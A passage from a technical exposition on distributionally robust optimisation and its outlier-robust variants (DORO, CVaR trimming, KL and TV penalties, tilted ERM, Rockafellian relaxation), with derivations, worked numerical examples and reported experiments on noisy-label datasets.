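is exact when ρ ≤ Var/(2(μ − ℓ_min)²). For non-negative losses μ − ℓ_min is at most μ, so ρ ≤ Var/(2μ²) suffices. The ten losses have mean 1.24 and variance 5.18, and the simpler condition allows any radius up to 1.69. At ρ = 0.1 the risk is therefore exactly 1.24 + √(0.2 × 5.18) = 2.26.

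When the condition fails, the formula is still an upper bound, but it can be a loose one. For the zero-one loss and a model with an error rate of 10%, the condition allows ρ up to 4.5. At ρ = 8 the formula gives 0.1 + √(16 × 0.09) = 1.3, although no error rate can exceed 1. Duchi and Namkoong show that when losses lie in an interval of length M, the DRO risk falls short of the formula by at most 2Mρ, which is informative only for small radii.

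When the aim is to control sampling error, the radius is small and shrinks like 1/N. For bounded losses and suitable model classes, the expected loss of the fitted model then exceeds its DRO risk on the sample by at most a term of order 1/N, with high probability. If the loss is convex in θ, so is the DRO risk, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Minimising the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation directly lacks this guarantee, because the standard deviation is generally not convex in θ even when the loss is.

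Other divergences behave similarly when ρ is small. For smooth f and bounded losses, Blanchet and colleagues expand the worst-case risk as μ + √(2ρ Var/f″(1)), with an error of order ρ. Every Cressie–Read divergence has f″(1) = 1, so the choice of k hardly matters at small radii. On the ten losses, the worst-case risks already differ at ρ = 0.1, with 2.42 for KL and 2.26 for chi-square.

### A hard radius or a fixed penalty

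Instead of forbidding distributions outside the ball, one can charge for distance and minimise the penalised risk

sup over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] − λD_f(Q‖P) }

with a fixed λ. By the derivation above, this equals the infimum over ν of λE_P[f*((ℓ − ν)/λ)] + ν. The DRO risk is therefore the smallest value of the penalised risk plus λρ, over all λ. A model that minimises the DRO risk also minimises the penalised risk at its own best λ, but the learner doesn't know this λ in advance, because it depends on the losses.

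With the chi-square divergence, the penalised risk is μ + Var/(2λ) as long as the weights stay non-negative. The λ that matches a radius ρ is √(Var/(2ρ)), so it grows with the spread of the losses. A hard radius therefore penalises the standard deviation, while a fixed λ penalises the variance, and the two respond differently to an outlier. For ρ = 0.1, the matching λ is 0.76 on the nine clean losses and 5.09 once the contaminated tenth is added. The contaminated point gets 23% of the weight under the hard radius, compared with 94% if λ stays at 0.76.

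### Fitting a small group inside the ball

The divergence balls protect every group of share α or more, as CVaR_α does, if their radius is large enough. Let Q be any distribution in the ambiguity set of CVaR_α, so that its density ratio never exceeds 1/α. Then E_P[w²] ≤ E_P[w]/α = 1/α, and its chi-square divergence is

½(E_P[w²] − 1) ≤ ½(1/α − 1).

A ball with this radius contains the whole ambiguity set of CVaR_α. Hence, with ρ = ½(1/α − 1),

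R_max(θ; P) ≤ CVaR_α(θ; P) ≤ R_DRO(θ; P).

A group that makes up exactly α of the population lies on the boundary of the ball, so a smaller ball would exclude it. For KL divergence, the same argument gives E_P[w log w] ≤ log(1/α). The table applies these radii to groups of at least 5%, for a model with loss 1 on 1% of the population and 0 elsewhere.

| Risk | Constraint that covers share α | At α = 0.05 | Bound on worst group risk |
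|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | density ratio at most 1/α | 20 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square | ρ = ½(1/α − 1) | 9.5 | 0.44 |
| KL | ρ = log(1/α) | 3.0 | 0.77 |

A group that makes up 5% of the data and contains all the errors has an error rate of 20%, so the CVaR bound is tight here. The other two bounds are looser because their balls also allow much more concentrated distributions. Zhai and colleagues use a larger chi-square radius, ½(1/α − 1)², which covers groups that make up a share α of the data when α is at most one half. At α = 0.05 the radius is 180.5, and the bound in this example rises to 100%, which no error rate can exceed.

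These radii are often too large for the variance formula. Under the zero-one loss, the formula is exact at ρ = ½(1/α − 1) only if the overall error rate is at most α. A learner who wants to protect small groups therefore usually needs the dual with its threshold.

The bounds assume the ball is centred on the clean distribution. Under Huber contamination, a clean group of share α is still a subpopulation of P_train with share at least (1 − ε)α, so CVaR computed on P_train at that level still bounds the group's risk. But this bound also covers the subpopulations the adversary added, and minimising it can lead to a worse model for the clean groups.

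### What one bad point does

When the worst-case weights are unique, the gradient of the DRO risk in θ is the average of the gradients at the training points under these weights. A point's weight thus measures its pull on the model. In the ten-loss example, with ρ = 0.1 for both divergences:

| Risk | Nine clean losses | All ten losses | Weight on the bad point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ERM) | 0.49 | 1.24 | 10% |
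| Chi-square | 0.64 | 2.26 | 23% |
| KL | 0.65 | 2.42 | 26% |
| CVaR_(1/3) | 0.90 | 3.09 | 30% |

The weights also determine how far training may raise the clean losses in order to lower the bad loss by 1. Under CVaR_(1/3), every clean loss may rise by up to 0.43, about four times as much as under ERM. None of the four risks levels off as the bad loss grows, so an adversary who can make that loss arbitrarily large can also make the risk arbitrarily large.

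More generally, the largest weight that a set of points can receive is the DRO risk of a loss that equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. The last column of the group table therefore also shows how much weight contaminated points can receive. If 1% of the data are contaminated and have the highest losses, CVaR_0.05 gives them 20% of the weight, while chi-square and KL, at the radii that protect a 5% group, can give them up to 44% and 77%, respectively.

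The consequences can be severe when the learner wants to protect very small groups. Duchi and Namkoong study a mixture of normally distributed populations with different centres, and estimate a single point under squared error. As a tends to zero, the minimiser of CVaR_a tends to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the population centres, regardless of each population's share. This is the right estimate for serving the worst-off population without group labels. But if the clean data lie around 0 and a contaminated cluster lies around 10, the estimate tends to 5 however few contaminated points there are, while ERM with 1% contamination would return 0.1.

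Even with a small radius, worst-case risk can favour the wrong model. Jin, Laeven and Lam compare two options in *A New Distributionally Robust Optimization Model Based on Maxiance Regularization*. Option X's losses are uniform between 5 and 7, except that 5% of them are 25 higher, and option Y's are uniform between 1.85 and 12.85. X has the lower true mean, 7.25 against 7.35, but in their sample of 1,000 draws from each, Y's mean was lower by 0.02. The sample standard deviations were 5.96 for X and 3.2 for Y, so a chi-square ball with ρ = 0.01 widens Y's lead to 0.41. The high losses here belong to X's true distribution. If they had been contamination, X's clean mean would have been 6 and choosing Y would have been a larger mistake. Jin and colleagues propose penalising half the mean absolute difference between two random draws instead, which was 1.70 for X and 1.85 for Y. This measure is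 less sensitive to outliers than the standard deviation, but a single extreme loss can still raise it without limit.

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training points and four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. With a small neural network, CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower and much less stable test accuracy than ERM, both on average and on the worst group. Their training losses fell steadily, which suggests the optimiser did not cause the problem. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 points with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became accurate and stable.

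That result alone is ambiguous, because the removed fifth of the data probably included difficult clean points as well as outliers. In a more convincing second test, the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset. ERM lost only a little accuracy, while both DRO methods became much less accurate and were unstable again. The researchers' remedy, the DORO risk, applies the same dual after trimming the highest losses.

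## The infimum over possible clean distributions

An ordinary DRO risk computed from the training data places its ball around P_train, outliers included. Zhai and colleagues keep the worst case over a ball but move the ball's centre. They consider every clean distribution P′ compatible with P_train and ε, compute the DRO risk of each, and keep the smallest. This is the DORO risk:

R_DORO(θ; P_train) = inf { R_DRO(θ; P′) : P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εR′ for some distribution R′ }

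The name stands for Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization. Since R_DRO(θ; P′) is itself a supremum, the learner's whole problem has three layers:

inf_θ inf_{P′} sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where P′ ranges over the compatible distributions and Q over the ball of radius ρ around P′.

### The order of the two operations

DORO takes the best case over contamination, which happens before the model is chosen, and the worst case over distribution shift, which happens afterward, so the infimum is outside the supremum. Blanchet and colleagues apply their optimistic strategy to the ordinary expected loss, whereas DORO applies it to a DRO risk.

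The ten-loss example shows how much this order matters. The DRO risk is CVaR_α with α = 1/3, and ε = 0.1. A learner who is also pessimistic about the contamination would replace the infimum over P′ with a supremum. P′ has density at most 1/(1 − ε) relative to P_train, and Q has density at most 1/α relative to P′, so Q can have density up to 1/(α(1 − ε)) relative to P_train. The resulting risk is CVaR_{α(1−ε)}, which here is the mean of the three highest losses, 3.37.

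A learner could also apply the shift before trimming, by taking the worst third of the training data and then discarding the highest-loss tenth of that third. With ten training points, this removes only a third of the contaminated point, and the risk is still 2.54. DORO trims first, which removes the contaminated point completely and gives a risk of 0.90.

The true clean distribution P is one of the compatible distributions, so its DRO risk lies between 0.90 and 3.37. It is 0.90 if the contaminated point is the one with loss 8.0, and 3.37 if it is the one with loss 0.1, because the clean data then include the 8.0. Ordinary DRO on clean data minimises an upper bound on the clean risk, but minimising the DORO risk does not, because the DORO risk is always the lower end of the range. Any guarantee therefore has to come from error bounds that assume something about the clean losses.

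According to *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019), a supremum over a TV ball resists outliers without optimism if it ranges only over distributions that satisfy a suitable assumption about clean data, and the resulting estimator is minimax optimal with unlimited data. The definition of the DORO risk makes no such assumption and relies on optimism to exclude outliers.

### Deriving the closed form

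As it stands, the definition asks for a search over infinitely many distributions P′, with another search over Q for each of them. The dual for the Cressie–Read family removes the search over Q. With c(ρ) and b as before,

R_DORO(θ; P_train) = inf_{P′} inf_η { c(ρ) E_{P′}[(ℓ − η)_+^b]^(1/b) + η }.

CVaR_α is the case with b = 1 and 1/α in place of c(ρ).

Both operations are now infima, and two infima can always change places, because either order gives the infimum over all pairs (P′, η). Exchanging the original infimum with the supremum would have required a minimax theorem, which holds only under extra conditions such as convexity and compactness. Since c(ρ) is positive and taking the b-th root preserves order, we can move the infimum over P′ all the way inside:

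R_DORO(θ; P_train) = inf_η { c(ρ) ( inf_{P′} E_{P′}[(ℓ − η)_+^b] )^(1/b) + η }.

Now fix η. Applied to the event that the loss is at most t, the cap on compatible distributions gives

P′(ℓ ≤ t) ≤ min{ 1, P_train(ℓ ≤ t)/(1 − ε) } for every t.

Suppose that exactly a share ε of P_train has a loss above some cutoff ℓ*, and that a loss of exactly ℓ* has probability zero. Let P* be P_train restricted to losses up to ℓ* and scaled up by 1/(1 − ε). Then P*(ℓ ≤ t) equals P_train(ℓ ≤ t)/(1 − ε) for t below ℓ*, and 1 for t above it. P* therefore reaches the bound at every t, so no compatible distribution has a higher probability of a loss at or below t.

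It remains to show that P* minimises the expectation. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail probabilities, so

E_{P′}[(ℓ − η)_+^b] = ∫ P′( (ℓ − η)_+^b > u ) du, with u from 0 to infinity.

Because (ℓ − η)_+^b never falls as the loss rises, the event inside the integral is simply that ℓ exceeds η + u^(1/b). P* makes the probability of this event as small as possible for every u, so it also minimises the integral. Nothing in the construction of P* involves η, which means that the same distribution is optimal for every η. Hence

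R_DORO(θ; P_train) = inf_η { c(ρ) E_{P_train}[(ℓ − η)_+^b | ℓ ≤ ℓ*]^(1/b) + η } = R_DRO(θ; P*).

To compute the DORO risk, then, one discards the highest ε share of losses and takes the ordinary DRO risk of the rest.

Zhai and colleagues prove this for the Cressie–Read family, but the argument also covers other f-divergences. In the general dual, the loss enters through the conjugate f*, which is non-decreasing because it is a supremum over non-negative t. For KL divergence, the DORO risk is therefore also the DRO risk of the trimmed data. The argument does not apply to balls based on transport distance, where the worst case depends on where the points lie as well as on their losses.

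No loss under P* exceeds ℓ*, so the DORO risk is at most ℓ* at any radius. It is finite even when heavy tails make the DRO risk of P_train infinite.

The infimum can also make the training objective non-convex. P* depends on θ, so the learner discards different points as the model changes. The DORO risk is a minimum over P′ of functions of θ, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. Suppose a third of the data lies at each of −1, 0 and 1, and we estimate a single number θ under squared error with ε = 1/3 and ρ = 0. At θ = 0.5 the learner discards the point at −1, and the risk is 0.25. At θ = −0.5 it discards the point at 1, and the risk is again 0.25. At θ = 0, halfway between these two minimisers, the risk is 0.5.

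Still, having only minimisations is convenient because the learner can minimise over θ, η and P′ jointly. Antil, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation*, use the same structure for engineering problems governed by partial differential equations. They write CVaR in its dual form, which makes the threshold a variable alongside the design, and then also minimise over perturbations of the assumed distribution. They describe combinations of optimistic and robust optimisation as relatively unexplored.

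### What the assumptions are for

Zhai and colleagues state the closed form for a continuous, non-negative loss ℓ and a continuous P_train. Their proof uses continuity only to obtain a cut ℓ* with exactly a share ε of the losses above it and none equal to it. Continuity of ℓ and P_train does not guarantee that the distribution of the losses has such a cut. For example, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), where the margin m is large when the classifier is confidently right. This loss is continuous, but it is zero whenever m is at least 1. If 95% of the training distribution has such a margin, only 5% of the losses are positive, and no cut has exactly 10% of the losses above it.

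P_train does not need to be continuous either. In classification, the labels are discrete, so the joint distribution of inputs and labels is not continuous. But when the inputs vary continuously, the cross-entropy loss usually takes each single value with probability zero, so the closed form still applies.

The closed form holds even when the loss can be negative. Zhai and colleagues assume a non-negative loss so that they can start an integral over losses at zero, but the derivation above integrates (ℓ − η)_+^b, which is never negative whatever the sign of ℓ. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the DORO risk. The closed form therefore also covers models that predict a probability density, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the density and can be negative. The error bounds, however, do depend on the sign of the loss.

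In a finite sample, individual loss values always have positive probability. If εN is a whole number and the losses on either side of the cutoff differ, the learner can drop the εN highest losses. Otherwise, it needs a more general formula.

### When the cut falls on a repeated loss

In general, choose ℓ* so that P_train(ℓ > ℓ*) ≤ ε and P_train(ℓ < ℓ*) ≤ 1 − ε. Such a value always exists. Write p for P_train(ℓ < ℓ*). P* again scales up everything below the cut by 1/(1 − ε) and drops everything above it. This accounts for a mass of p/(1 − ε), and the missing mass 1 − p/(1 − ε) goes to the value ℓ* itself. The formula becomes

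R_DORO(θ; P_train) = inf_η { c(ρ) [ A(η) + (1 − p/(1 − ε)) (ℓ* − η)_+^b ]^(1/b) + η },

where A(η) = E_{P_train}[(ℓ − η)_+^b · 1{ℓ < ℓ*}]/(1 − ε), and 1{ℓ < ℓ*} equals 1 below the cut and 0 elsewhere.

This P* is compatible with the data. Since P_train(ℓ ≤ ℓ*) is at least 1 − ε, the mass at the cut is at most P_train(ℓ = ℓ*)/(1 − ε), which is within the cap. P* also attains the bound on P′(ℓ ≤ t) at every t, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

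With ε = 0.15, for example, the learner must remove one and a half of the ten points, namely the point with loss 8.0 and half of the point with loss 1.2. Here p = 0.8, so the remaining half has a weight of 1 − 0.8/0.85, or 5.9%, while each point with a lower loss has a weight of 11.8%.

When losses take few values, P* must keep part of the probability mass at the cut. Under the zero-one loss, suppose a model errs on 30% of the training distribution and ε = 0.1. The cut is at ℓ* = 1, and P* keeps two thirds of the errors, which gives an error rate of 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Dropping every point at the cut would leave only correct predictions, so the risk would be zero for every model with an error rate of 10% or more.

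Zhai and colleagues divide the mass at the cut among the points there in proportion to their training probability. Any other split that respects the cap gives the same risk but can give a different gradient, because two points with equal losses may have different gradients.

### CVaR-DORO as a mean between two quantiles

For CVaR the minimisation over η is unnecessary. Let q(u) be the upper u-quantile of the loss, the value that a share u of P_train exceeds. P* contains the losses below q(ε), which make up a share 1 − ε of P_train. The worst share α of P* is thus a share α(1 − ε) of P_train, and it starts where the trimming stops:

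CVaR-DORO = 1/(α(1 − ε)) · ∫ q(u) du, with u from ε to ε + α(1 − ε).

Repeated losses need no special treatment here, since they only make q flat over some stretch.

In the ten-loss example with α = 1/3, the integral runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and covers the second, third and fourth highest losses. Their mean is (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.90, compared with 3.09 for ordinary CVaR. The dual gives the same value at η = 0.6. The mean excess over η on the nine remaining points is 0.1, so the objective is 3 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.90.

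For chi-square DORO at ρ = 0.1, the variance formula is exact on the nine remaining losses and gives 0.489 + √(0.2 × 0.117) = 0.64. Both DORO risks equal the corresponding DRO risks of the nine clean losses because the contaminated point has the highest loss in this example.

The quantile form connects CVaR-DORO to older work. In *Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, You and Liu (2026) study interval CVaR, the mean loss between two quantiles, which they credit to Liu and Pang. CVaR-DORO is the interval CVaR between quantile levels (1 − ε)(1 − α) and 1 − ε, counted from the lowest loss. You and Liu trace trimming to two regression methods that Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, and the objectives of both are limits of CVaR-DORO under squared error. Setting α = 1 gives the trimmed mean of the squared errors, the objective of least trimmed squares.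 As α tends to zero, CVaR-DORO tends to q(ε), the loss at the cut. If ε also tends to one half, the limit is the median squared error, the objective of least median of squares.

At the other extreme, ε = 0 leaves P_train as the only compatible distribution, so the DORO risk is the ordinary DRO risk. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only its centre for every divergence in the Cressie–Read family, and the DORO risk is the trimmed mean. Li and colleagues propose that any method for handling both outliers and distribution shift should become standard DRO when there are no outliers, and a standard method for learning with outliers when there is no shift. The DORO formula meets both conditions. However, Li and colleagues object that Zhai and colleagues' theoretical guarantees rest on unconventional assumptions and so do not reproduce the classical guarantees at ρ = 0.

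The limit ε = 0 also differs from every positive ε in a way that changing α cannot correct. You and Liu ask whether a small change in the data distribution can cause a large change in the fitted parameters. They measure the change in the distribution by the Prokhorov metric, under which moving a tiny share of the data very far still counts as small. For a class of nonlinear regression models, they show that the fit is stable in this sense if and only if the method trims the highest losses, whether or not it also leaves out the lowest losses, as CVaR does.

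If the adversary may also have deleted clean data, the infimum ranges over a TV ball around P_train. The most favourable P′ then moves the highest ε share of losses to the lowest possible loss instead of dropping it. As long as α ≤ 1 − ε, the worst share α of P′ does not include the moved mass, so the risk is the mean loss between the upper quantiles ε and ε + α. In the example, this is 0.86 instead of 0.90. The result equals CVaR-DORO under Huber contamination with α/(1 − ε) in place of α, so allowing for deletions has the same effect as slightly raising the minimum size of the groups protected.

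### Setting ε above or below the true fraction

The learner rarely knows the true contamination fraction, which we call ε₀ here. Any ε between ε₀ and one half is admissible, in the sense that the true P remains among the compatible distributions. To see this, write P_train = (1 − ε₀)P + ε₀R₀ and move some of the clean mass into the second term:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + ε · [ (ε − ε₀)P + ε₀R₀ ]/ε.

The bracket divided by ε is a probability distribution, so this is a valid Huber mixture with fraction ε. The learner just counts some clean data as contamination. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar optimistic layer to a smoother method related to DRO, and also assumes that ε is at least the true contamination level.

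Some admissible values of ε are better than others. A larger ε allows more candidates P′, which can lower the infimum but cannot raise it. The table shows this for the ten losses, where ε₀ = 0.1.

| ε | Trimmed mean | Chi-square DORO, ρ = 0.1 | CVaR-DORO, α = 1/3 | CVaR-DORO if 8.0 becomes 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.09 | 24.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.65 | 2.05 | 13.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
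| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If ε is too small, part of the contaminated point remains after trimming, and the adversary can still raise the risk without limit. If ε is too large, the adversary gains nothing in this example, but the learner ignores the highest clean losses. At ε = 0.2 the clean loss of 1.2 no longer affects any of the three risks, so reducing it slightly would not lower any of them.

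A badly served group would have some of the highest clean losses, so trimming too much can remove a large share of a small group. Suppose that ε₀ = 0.01, that the contaminated points have the highest losses, and that the learner sets ε = 0.05 to be safe. The learner then trims an extra 4% of the training distribution, all of it clean. A group that makes up 5% of the clean distribution accounts for at least 4.95% of the training distribution, so the learner might discard about four fifths of the group.

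Zhai and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and varied ε. With α = 0.2, average accuracy fell slightly as ε grew, while accuracy on the worst of 16 groups first rose and then fell. Both versions of DORO did best on the worst group at ε = 0.005, and they conjecture that the true noise level is close to this. The peak could also occur because trimming removes many photographs of blond men, the smallest group, which has only 1,387. About 814 photographs make up 0.005 of the training set, so if many of those trimmed came from this group, worst-group accuracy could start to fall well before trimming had removed all the noise.

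## Penalties in place of a fixed trimming fraction

Hard trimming needs a value for ε, and it treats two points on either side of the cut very differently even if their losses are almost equal. A learner can instead reweight the data freely in its own favour and pay for moving away from P_train. With a price λ per unit of divergence, the penalised risk is

inf over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] + λD_f(Q‖P_train) }.

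This mirrors the penalised DRO risk, in which an adversary picks Q to make the loss large.

### The Kullback–Leibler penalty

For the KL divergence the minimum has a closed form. Let Z = E_{P_train}[exp(−ℓ/λ)], and let Q* be the distribution with density ratio w* = exp(−ℓ/λ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives ℓ = −λ log Z − λ log w*. For any Q with density ratio w, it follows that

E_Q[ℓ] + λKL(Q‖P_train) = −λ log Z + λE_Q[log w − log w*] = −λ log Z + λKL(Q‖Q*).

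The last term is never negative and vanishes only at Q = Q*. Hence

inf over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] + λKL(Q‖P_train) } = −λ log E_{P_train}[exp(−ℓ/λ)],

and the best weights are proportional to exp(−ℓ/λ). For non-negative losses Z is at most 1, so the formula, unlike the pessimistic KL risk, needs no condition on the tails.

On the ten-loss example with λ = 1, the value is 0.542 and the contaminated point has a weight of about 0.00006. Other prices give quite different weights:

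| Method | Value | Weight on loss 0.1 | Weight on loss 1.2 | Weight on loss 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 | 51% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.54 | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.006% |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 0.88 | 11.7% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| ERM (λ → ∞) | 1.24 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trimming, ε = 0.1 | 0.49 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0 |

No λ reproduces the last row, because the KL weights fall smoothly as the loss rises, while trimming has a sharp cutoff. ε is a share of the data, but λ has the units of the loss, so doubling every loss changes the KL weights exactly as halving λ would. Trimming depends only on the order of the losses. The penalty also reweights clean data. At λ = 1, the weights on the nine clean losses range from 15.6% down to 5.2%, and the risk is 0.437, compared with a mean loss of 0.489. For large λ, the risk is approximately μ − Var/(2λ), so for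 the same mean loss, the learner can lower the risk by leaving some losses much higher than others.

Since −λ log is a decreasing function, minimising this risk over θ is the same as running ERM with the loss 1 − exp(−ℓ/λ), which never exceeds 1 if ℓ is non-negative. That gives a simple guarantee under Huber contamination. Write S(θ) = E_P[exp(−ℓ/λ)] for the clean "fit score", let θ* maximise it, and let θ̂ minimise the penalised risk on P_train. The adversary's points add between 0 and ε to the average of exp(−ℓ/λ), so (1 − ε)S(θ̂) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)S(θ*), or

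S(θ̂) ≥ S(θ*) − ε/(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1, the adversary can lower the learner's fit score by at most 0.11, whatever points it adds. But a group that makes up 5% of the clean data contributes at most 0.05 to the score, so a model can fail this group entirely and still satisfy the bound.

### Which contamination sets a penalty represents

A penalty with f equal to zero up to 1/(1 − ε) and infinite above it represents Huber contamination exactly. It only restates the constraint as a penalty, so Q must obey the cap on compatible distributions, and the result is the trimmed mean for every λ.

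The KL penalty does not represent the Huber set. At λ = 1 the point with loss 0.1 has 1.56 times its original weight, and the cap at ε = 0.1 is 1.11. For a fixed model, the penalty selects the same Q as a KL ball of some radius (0.15 here), but the radius changes with the model. There is a one-sided link to ε. Every compatible distribution has a density of at most 1/(1 − ε), hence a KL divergence of at most log(1/(1 − ε)), and so

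−λ log E_{P_train}[exp(−ℓ/λ)] − λ log(1/(1 − ε)) ≤ E_P[ℓ].

Each λ thus gives a valid lower bound on the clean risk. On the ten losses with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.436 at λ = 1 and peaks at about 0.456 near λ = 2. The trimmed mean gives a tighter bound of 0.489.

A total variation (TV) penalty comes closer to a contamination set. In *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024) add a penalty of γ per unit of TV. Moving mass from a point to the one with the smallest loss, ℓ_min, lowers the average loss by the difference between the two losses and raises the penalty by γ, per unit of mass moved. Their theorem shows that the best reweighting therefore removes every point with a loss above ℓ_min + γ, gives its mass to the points with the smallest loss, and leaves the others unchanged. The penalised risk is then the mean of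 the clipped losses min(ℓ, ℓ_min + γ). On the ten losses with γ = 2, the cutoff is 2.1 and the risk is 0.65.

Minimizing the average loss over reweightings of the ten points within a TV ball of radius 0.1 would give the same Q. For any fixed model, the TV penalty is equivalent to such a constraint, with the radius ε equal to the share of losses above the cut. That share changes as training changes the losses. Chen, Chern and colleagues suggest resetting γ at each reweighting so that the share matches an estimate of the contamination, which in effect brings back a fixed trimming fraction.

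Jiang and Xie's distributionally favourable optimisation uses a hard constraint. It minimises jointly over the model and all distributions in an ambiguity set, with no penalty for distance within the set.

### Negative tilting

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the objective

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(tℓ_i) ),

with a tilt t of either sign. Setting t = −1/λ gives the optimistic KL formula, and t = 1/λ gives the pessimistic one, so a single parameter leads from the smallest loss through ERM to the largest. They prove that the gradient is a weighted average of the points' gradients with weights proportional to exp(tℓ_i). For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they also show that the variance of the losses at the fitted model does not increase as t grows.

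Their experiments on outliers use t = −2, or λ = 0.5. In one, the researchers replaced a share of the training targets with random numbers, then trained a linear model to predict the activity of chemical compounds. The table gives the root-mean-square error on clean test data.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.74 |
| Huber's robust loss | 1.16 | 1.78 | 4.74 |
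| Negative tilt | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| ERM on the clean points only | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

A method can cope with 80% noise here, despite the limit of ε < 1/2 for adversarial data, because these outliers are random and no single model fits many of them at once. However, Li, Beirami and colleagues saw the tilted model overfit when the noise was both heavy and structured.

In the earlier example, nine tenths of the data lie at 0 and one tenth at 90. Under squared error with λ = 1, the tilted risk has a local minimum at 0, with value log(1/0.9) = 0.11, and another at 90, with value log(1/0.1) = 2.3. The lower minimum is the correct one because most of the data lie at 0. If four fifths of the data lay at 90, the minimum at 90 would be lower. Even with only a tenth of the data at 90, gradient descent that starts near 90 stays near it.

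In image classification on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, negative tilting reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ERM and 75.0% for generalised cross-entropy, a loss that Zhang and Sabuncu designed for noisy labels. With 20% wrong, generalised cross-entropy was slightly ahead, at 80.5% against 79.5%. The two methods are closely related. If ℓ is cross-entropy and p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, then exp(−ℓ/λ) = p^(1/λ), so the bounded loss above is 1 − p^(1/λ). Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q. On a full dataset the two methods have the same minimisers when q = 1/λ, so the experiment mostly compares parameter values and the methods' behaviour on small batches.

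Sampling error is a smaller problem under negative tilt than one might expect with heavy-tailed losses. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between the expected loss and the tilted risk of the sample for unbounded losses. If the loss has a finite moment of order 1 + κ, with κ between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks like N^(−κ/(1+κ)), which is N^(−1/2) when the variance is finite. The tilt has to weaken as N grows, because a fixed λ would leave a gap of roughly Var/(2λ) however large the sample.

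The same algebra applies to wrong labels in preference training, where a language model learns from human choices between two answers. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss on a pair is −log s, where s is the probability that the model implies for the recorded choice. The optimistic weight is then s^(1/λ). At λ = 1, a pair with s = 0.05 has one nineteenth of the weight of a pair with s = 0.95. Ordinary training scales each pair's gradient by 1 − s, which is largest where the label contradicts the model. The optimistic weight at λ = 1 changes this factor to s(1 − s), which is close to zero both for pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model and for pairs the model already fits well. A pessimistic KL penalty instead gives weights s^(−1/λ), which amplify the contradictions. Either kind of method may be described as distributionally robust, but the sign of the exponent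 shows whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. The optimistic kind also reduces the influence of annotators whose tastes really do differ from the majority's, because their choices look like mistakes.

### Rockafellian relaxation

The idea of optimising over the model and the weights together has a more general theory behind it. A Rockafellian is a function of a decision and a perturbation that equals the original objective when the perturbation is zero. Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2022), in *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations*, perturb the probabilities of the data points and minimise

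Σ (p_i + u_i) ℓ_i(θ) + a penalty on u

over θ and u jointly, where the p_i + u_i must again form a probability distribution.

One of their examples shows that even a tiny amount of contamination can mislead ERM. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be zθ + (1 − θ)/2. All clean data have z = 0, so θ = 1 is best. If a share ε of the data is placed at z = 1/ε, the mean loss becomes (1 + θ)/2, and ERM returns θ = 0 for every ε > 0. Taking a worst case over distributions would only raise the objective. With the KL penalty at λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the risk is 0.5 at θ = 0 and about 0.01 at θ = 1, so the learner chooses θ = 1.

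Their main result for divergence penalties, including KL, concerns a sequence of contaminated distributions that approaches the clean one on a finite set of data points. If the penalty weight λ grows without limit, but slowly enough that λ times the remaining error in the probabilities tends to zero, then any limit of the optimistic solutions minimises the clean risk. The losses can be non-convex, discontinuous or infinite. For a penalty on Σ|u_i|, which is twice the TV distance, a sufficiently large fixed λ is enough, and the learner need not know how fast the error shrinks. These theorems cover only vanishing contamination and give no error bound for a learner whose data stay 10% contaminated.

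Royset and colleagues call the effect "negative regularization", because optimizing over u subtracts a non-negative term from the empirical risk. They alternate between training the network for ten passes over the data and moving the weights halfway to their new optimum. They tested this on 18,623 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2, 65% of them mislabelled, and accuracy on clean test images levelled off at about 72%. In a similar test by Chen, Chern and colleagues, reweighting raised accuracy from 46% to 67% with 65% wrong labels, and from 77% to 96% with 60%. When 65% of labels are wrong at random, 35% of each digit's images still have the correct label and 32.5% have each of the wrong ones, so the correct label is slightly more common than either. No method would have worked if an adversary had given each digit one consistent wrong label.

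On CIFAR-10, Chen, Chern and colleagues supplied the true share of wrong labels. With 30% of labels wrong, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.5% for cross-entropy and from 86.3% to 90.0% for squared error. For mean absolute error, it fell from 88.3% to 83.0%, with large variation between runs. That loss is already bounded, which may be why removing points did not help. For squared error, overstating the contamination by five percentage points lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

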